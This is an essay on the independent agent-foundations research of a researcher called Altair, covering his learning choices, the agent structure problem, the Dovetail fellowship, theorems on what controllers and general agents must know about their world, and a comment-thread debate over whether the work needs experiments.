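Another commenter feared that this emphasis would make research short-sighted. They argued that good research depends on taste, including the sense that there is something interesting nobody else has seen. Other people can't give much feedback on that sense, because if it were easy to explain, somebody would probably have had the idea already. Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and took about ten years to turn it into a theory. In that time he spoke to few people about it and did very little experimental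 work. The commenter wrote that people under pressure to show quick results would end up doing "science under the streetlight", a reference to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where the light is better, instead of where he dropped them.

The commenter who had asked the question agreed that the danger was real. But they thought people could develop research taste deliberately, with effort, and needed to try because AI was advancing and time was short. They said they were asking for some attention to feedback, and that it was premature to object that this would ruin the research. They admitted that they could offer little support for their view of taste. They also thought that Altair in particular was probably already doing everything that made sense.

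Einstein is a weaker example than he looks, because people remember him for a hunch that was right, and nobody writes about the physicists who spent ten years on a hunch that came to nothing. He also had Maxwell's equations, a well-tested theory of light that any new idea had to fit. Agent foundations has no equivalent, so a researcher with poor taste could take longer to discover that their taste is poor. But the streetlight problem is real in alignment. Testing a current AI model gives quick feedback much more easily than asking what an agent is, and if the field rewarded only quick feedback, researchers would stop asking that question. A participant in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* similarly argued that it is a mistake to demand a clear path to impact from all research, and that this standard suits a field better once it has some foundations.

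When someone asked why he didn't study neural networks, Altair conceded that his plan involved "a really long feedback loop" and said that he regularly checked whether his ideas could still apply to machine-learning systems in principle. This check would catch a theory that had drifted into pure mathematics, but a theory could pass it for years and still be useless.

### Whether he was suited to it

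Despite all this, Altair believed that he was an especially good fit for independent research in a field without a paradigm, leaving aside how good he was at it. He wrote that he spent all day restraining himself from investigating everything near him. He had more questions than time, and he found working out the basic concepts of a subject the most exciting part. He also didn't care much about status or whether other people understood what he was doing. If the optimization project turned out to be useless, he wrote, his main regret would be the time it had taken away from alignment.

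Altair loved the subject, but he still needed someone working beside him to put in enough hours. His indifference to status helped more, because it let him spend a year on something that impressed few people without becoming discouraged. But other people's reactions were among the very few signs he had of whether his work was good, and a researcher who can comfortably ignore a lukewarm response may also persist too long with a bad idea. Altair seems to have been aware of this risk. He enjoyed the response just as much despite its being lukewarm, but he counted it as evidence and spent much of December asking whether to stop.

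Two other researchers' accounts suggest that the indifference was an advantage. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is by another former software engineer, who spent part of 2023 trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks. He also struggled to work enough hours. At first he thought this was a general productivity problem, but he later realised that he didn't know how to begin the tasks. He often needed more information from his collaborator but was slow to ask, because he assumed that a smarter person wouldn't need to. In a two-week research sprint, he got stuck within days of his partner leaving to work separately, and gave up. He did enjoy a small experiment on a language model that he and a colleague finished and wrote up in a day or two. He concluded that he needed an organisation around him to finish work that didn't excite him, and took a job with the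 British government's AI task force.

The other researcher contracted for MIRI until September 2023, then worked alone on deciding which kinds of alignment research were worth doing. They gave themselves until the end of the month, missed the deadline, and spent two more months on the same questions while their output fell to almost nothing. They avoided talking to people because they were embarrassed by how little they had to show. In January they joined a machine-learning course in London, where they easily worked ten-hour days and explained their half-formed ideas to anyone willing to listen. Another researcher there spent a weekend helping them build a first version of an experiment, and they left the course with a project.

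Both of them lost time because they were ashamed to show others how little they had done, and Altair describes nothing like that. But both recovered by working with other people, which he had barely tried.

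## Choosing what to learn and what to do next, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2022 Altair didn't know how good he was at mathematics. Most of his evidence came from college and had, as he put it, expired. In *My first year in AI alignment* he writes that he could usually follow the first chapter of any mathematics textbook and had a good intuition for the subject, but that the details took a lot of effort and he often skipped them. He thought his intuition was good enough for finding concepts and guessing at possible theorems, though he had still not proved a theorem.

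Altair wondered whether he was so far behind that he should spend half a year working through a handful of textbooks, but he was put off because none of that time would go directly towards alignment. He knew the basics of neural networks and of gradient descent, the usual procedure for training them, but was unsure whether he also needed to understand transformers, the design behind large language models. Other people were far ahead of him in machine learning, and he rated himself a mediocre software engineer. He kept deciding not to study more of it, though he would have gone to MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp for alignment researchers, if he had got a place.

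### Problems first, then textbooks

By June 2023 Altair's rule for learning mathematics was to start with problems and study a new field only after noticing a few times that it would have helped. He put his level at about halfway through the first semester of graduate school, and he knew that if he followed his inclinations he would try to learn all of mathematics first and never get to the research. The rule led him to dynamical systems, which he had known almost nothing about and which became the basis of his optimization framework. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* he judged that the rule had worked well, and that he was now ready to spend much more of his time on the equivalent of graduate courses. The rule has a weakness, because it is hard to notice that you need a field you have never heard of, but it did keep him from putting off research to study mathematics.

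He ruled out machine learning because he saw no sense in training networks himself or proving theorems about particular transformers, which far more people were already doing. He has kept to this, and in 2025 he remarked that some people found it weird that he never ran PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. He also left out decision theory and game theory, which MIRI had covered and which had never interested him much.

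In the agenda, Altair said he thought that one more person would do more good by helping to slow down AI development than by joining agent foundations. He stayed in the field because he believed he was much better at theory than at anything else he could do for the cause. That argument depends on his being good at theory, which he had been unsure about in January.

Altair gave himself until the end of 2024 to gather enough material for a paper and until the end of 2027 to build up a body of results.

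### The agent structure problem

His next major question was whether something that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant had asked this in 2019, and John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, had offered a bounty for progress on it. Altair began working on the question in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which a research lead recruits a team for a project. He led six people for a few hours a week, including Alfred Harwood, who later ran Dovetail with him, and Mateusz Bagiński, who later criticised measuring optimization by rankings alone.

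That April, Altair published the team's starting point, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. He used "agent-like behaviour" to mean steering the world towards some target across many different environments, which is roughly what he had tried to define in 2022. "Agent-like structure" referred to how a system works internally. His working hypothesis was that this structure has three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of what the agent values.

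To turn this into mathematics, he imagines a large collection of "policies", a neutral word for anything that receives observations and chooses actions. He imagines running each policy in every environment in some varied class, scoring it and discarding the low scorers. He then asks whether the remaining policies have agent structure. The environments have to be varied because a simple trick might otherwise be enough to score well. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that just followed the left-hand wall would always get out.

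A look-up table is a more awkward case, because it could list the right action for every possible sequence of observations and score perfectly without modelling or planning anything. But even with only two possible observations at each step, the table needs more than a million rows to cover all the sequences 20 steps long. Altair therefore limits the length of a policy's description, so that a table fits only if someone can compress it, and the method of compression then counts as structure. He can't set the limit too low, though, because no ten-line program does well at everything.

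He hoped for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a machine-learning model must have, based on its size, running time and performance. In 2024 he didn't even have a conjecture, because he had not defined "agent structure" or most of the other terms. He wrote that a disproof would excite him just as much. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* explains why: if systems can perform reliably in many environments without being agents, some of them may be both useful and much less dangerous. Either a proof or a disproof would therefore help, but the question is hard to abandon because failing to prove the theorem doesn't settle it.

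### Hiring collaborators

In 2022 Altair had paid students to sit beside him and do their own work, but by the autumn of 2024 he was paying people to do his kind of research. He had more problems to study than he could ever work on himself, and he wanted to find out whether he should lead other researchers. He had first tried this at the camp, and he set up a fellowship as a second trial. He named the group Dovetail so that it would be identified with a research agenda rather than with him.

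Altair described the fellowship in early 2025 in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three, and a member of his camp team became the fourth fellow. He funded the fellowship from a $60,000 LTFF grant, though the fund would have let him keep all of it as salary. By mid-February he had spent about $24,000 of the grant on the fellows, which paid for roughly 1,000 hours of research. He spent another $2,600 on a website. The fellowship ran for three months, and he then extended it by four.

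The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair encouraged the explanations because he thinks most research is badly explained, and because people learn where their understanding stops when they try to explain something. The fellows also began arranging meetings to read papers and textbooks together, which he found incredibly helpful. Two years earlier, he had felt "meh" about seeking out this sort of contact.

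The one mistake he identified was letting all four fellows choose the project that interested them most. This gave them little reason to collaborate, and he couldn't keep up with the technical side of four separate projects, even when he had suggested them. He later thought some fellows would have been equally happy with projects closer to the others'.

### Three years without a result

In the same retrospective he wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He also listed evidence in his favor. He was teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum, and it seemed to be going well. He kept getting invited to conferences, he could hold his own in technical conversations, and thinking about mathematics felt more natural to him than eating or sleeping. He had received funding, and several people had chosen to spend a lot of their time in his groups. But he discounted the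 funding and the participation because he had seen others repeatedly get money and followers without, in his opinion, using them well.

Altair gave several reasons why the group had no papers. Results worth communicating in agent foundations seem to take more than three months. He lacked the advantages of a team that trains a small model and runs an experiment, which can often write a coherent paper whatever the outcome, or of a professor with an established lab, who can split off small projects from a larger one. He also called the lack of papers partly "a skill issue on my part", since he could think of other researchers who had produced the kind of results he wanted in three months. He was open to the idea that aiming for papers might lead to more results, but he was not aiming for them.

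Read literally, Altair may have met his target for the end of 2024, which was only to have content that could coherently go into a paper, even one that attracted no interest. In 2025 he guessed that a different sort of person could have written papers from the group's material, but he thought they would mostly have wasted readers' time. The material therefore fell short of his own standard for publication, which was the more useful test because dull papers wouldn't have shown that the research was making progress.

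He responded by leaning slightly further towards leading. He thought much of his value to the fellows came from general experience, since he was in his mid-thirties and had worked at several companies, while everyone he worked with was notably younger. That doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone who is unsure of his research judgement depends on it more once other people are working on the problems he picks.

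### The ARIA fellowship

In 2025 the group received a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Harwood is based in Britain and Altair near San Francisco.

Their advertisement for new fellows, Dovetail (2025), offered the equivalent of £36,000 a year for ten weeks, with a possible extension to a full year. The extension addressed a problem Altair had met twice, at the camp and in the first fellowship, where people had spent most of their three months learning the background. He and Harwood now expected that to take about six weeks. They wanted four to six people ready for graduate-level mathematics, from keen undergraduates to postdocs. The work would be purely mathematical, but the theorems were supposed to apply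 to machine-learning systems.

They also listed specific projects. One was to extend a 2004 theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, for instance from reductions in entropy to changes in utility. Another was to find more plausible assumptions for a recent proof that capable agents contain models of their world. By early 2026 the fellows were presenting their work in public. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists talks by Winter Cross on "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", a title close to the agent structure problem, and by Santiago Cifuentes on world models.

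### What a controller has to know

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns a controller that acts once on an environment to make its final state more predictable. Entropy here has its standard meaning, an average over all the possible states. The theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

ΔH is the entropy the controller removes. ΔH_blind is the most any controller could remove without observing the environment, whatever the starting probabilities. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state X and the action A, or the number of bits someone would learn about the starting state from seeing only the action. A controller must therefore have at least one bit of information about the environment for each bit of entropy it removes beyond ΔH_blind.

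Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, so that it has one bit of entropy, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, the final position is as uncertain as before, whether the controller always flips the switch or flips it at random. A controller that can see the switch can flip it only when it is up, so the switch always ends up down. This removes one bit of entropy, and the controller's action reveals one bit of information about where the switch started. If the controller's sensor is right only 90% of the time, it removes about 0.53 bits, and its action carries about 0.53 bits of information.

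If the environment also has a button that sets the switch to down from either position, a controller can remove the whole bit by blindly pressing it every time. ΔH_blind is then one bit, so success no longer shows that the controller observed anything. This is a serious restriction for the agent structure problem, because many real environments contain something like that button. Mutual information is also much less than a world model. For example, a thermostat's behaviour carries information about a room's temperature, but nobody thinks the thermostat has a model of how heating works.

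Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get closer to a real world model. They work at Google DeepMind, outside Altair's group. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can see. It can get from any state to any other, and the odds of what each action leads to never change. It can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and it succeeds at each sequence at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From such an agent's choices alone, they prove, someone can reconstruct the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

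√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The trick is to offer the agent bets. Imagine a robot and a door that sometimes opens when pushed. The robot has to push the door 100 times, but first it moves left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet on more than k. A competent robot picks the likelier side. If it switches from right to left when k reaches about 30, the door must open about 30% of the time, and the questioner learns this without touching the door. According to the formula, if the door opens 50% of the time, an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent reveals that rate to within ten percentage points.

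Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, yield no useful estimate. An imperfect agent may also know little about rare events.

This result bears directly on Altair's question, but it settles less of it than the title suggests. The proof uses only the agent's behavior, so a giant look-up table that performed well enough would also "contain" a world model in this sense, because someone could reconstruct the world from its answers. Altair had been trying to exclude such tables. The result therefore shows that a capable agent must have the information in a world model, but not that it contains a separate model and a planner that uses it.

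Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent no longer has to see the whole state of the world, and it may choose its actions partly at random. Cifuentes proves that an agent that chooses randomly still contains a world model, provided it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent, although the reconstructed model is less accurate. It was plausible that such an agent wouldn't need one, because randomised algorithms often solve a problem with less understanding than deterministic ones need. He also shows that the agent can be less general. Goals with only two alternatives are enough, and their number grows exponentially with their length, whereas the number of goals that the original theorem requires grows doubly exponentially.

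Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025 and dated his paper 4 February 2026. In about three months he had answered a question from the group's own list, with the sort of paper the group had lacked a year earlier. He produced the proof, building on an original idea from DeepMind. Altair and Harwood can take some credit for recognising that the result was worth extending, an ability Altair had claimed for himself in 2022.

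### Theorems with AI help

Another 2026 fellow worked on a weakness of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem: under it, any predictable outcome is a success, even one nobody wants. In the fellow's example, a person must go out each day, with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. Someone who stays at home every day fails in a perfectly predictable way, so the blind controller in the original theorem looks excellent, and the theorem is uninformative about a person who gets the umbrella right 99% of the time.

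The fellow replaced entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of results is from a chosen goal distribution. Staying at home now scores badly, and the new theorem shows that the person with the umbrella must have information about the weather. The bound includes a correction term that the fellow could not fully remove. The fellow also used known mathematics to give a step-by-step procedure for calculating how well an uninformed agent could do, so that others could apply the theorem to actual cases.

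The fellow had significant help with the proofs from the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote the post without them. In 2022 Altair had worried that he found it easy to think of possible theorems but laborious to work out the details. By 2026 a researcher could give much of that work to AI. This may also revive a plan he had dropped. During the first fellowship he tried to hire people to write out two older theorems about controllers in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but gave up because it would have cost far too much.

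But theorems are also weaker evidence of good research than they were. Altair had listed them among the few signs that might show his own research was good. When proofs are easy to produce, a group can collect many of them without getting any closer to a theory that helps with AI safety, so more depends on whether it has chosen the right things to prove.

### The dispute over experiments

Altair had defended his choice of direction in August 2025, in *Agent foundations*. He wrote that he had never thought he needed an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand, and he believes people already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding. He compares the subject to the theory of computation, which people largely worked out before they had computers.

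The longest reply in the comments came from an anonymous critic with no role in AI safety, who thought this was likely to lead to self-deception. The critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures a real system, there are many similar ones that don't, and that we can tell them apart only by observation. In the critic's view, people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. The critic added that we can already study humans and current AI models as agents, and questioned why a theory that applied to neither would apply to the first dangerous AI.

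Another commenter listed ideas that began as pure thought, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic replied that scientists had kept such ideas because they later survived experimental tests. Altair answered that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He was "constantly fretting" about whether his assumptions matched the world, and once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he didn't have one yet, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. He wrote that the entire purpose was to reduce the risk from AI in practice.

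His reply is partly reasonable, since nobody can test a theory that doesn't exist. But he told another critic, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wanted testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that current models don't show what he is studying. If current models will be good enough to test the theory later, researchers can probably use them now to get some idea of which definitions are hopeless.

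Commenters also questioned the comparison with computing. Altair had written that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. One commenter doubted this, believing that Turing's practical work on machines had grown out of his theory. Another recalled from a biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident of his version. The disagreement matters because Turing had a precise question to answer, while Dovetail's problems have no well-defined criteria for success, as the group acknowledges in *Our research agenda*. Part of its work is to find definitions that people will accept. Bagiński, who was sympathetic to the post, thought that agents might be like computation, but might also be like complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat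 things and have to simulate or observe the rest.

The critic had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to argue against reasoning about intelligence as if it were physics. Ngo then commented in the thread that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something close to the view he used to criticise.

The work on world models suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Besides proving their theorem, Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on an agent as it learned. The world model they recovered became more accurate as the agent mastered longer goals, and the method worked even when the agent badly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence. They could not have learned this from the proof alone, and the experiment didn't require a dangerous AI.
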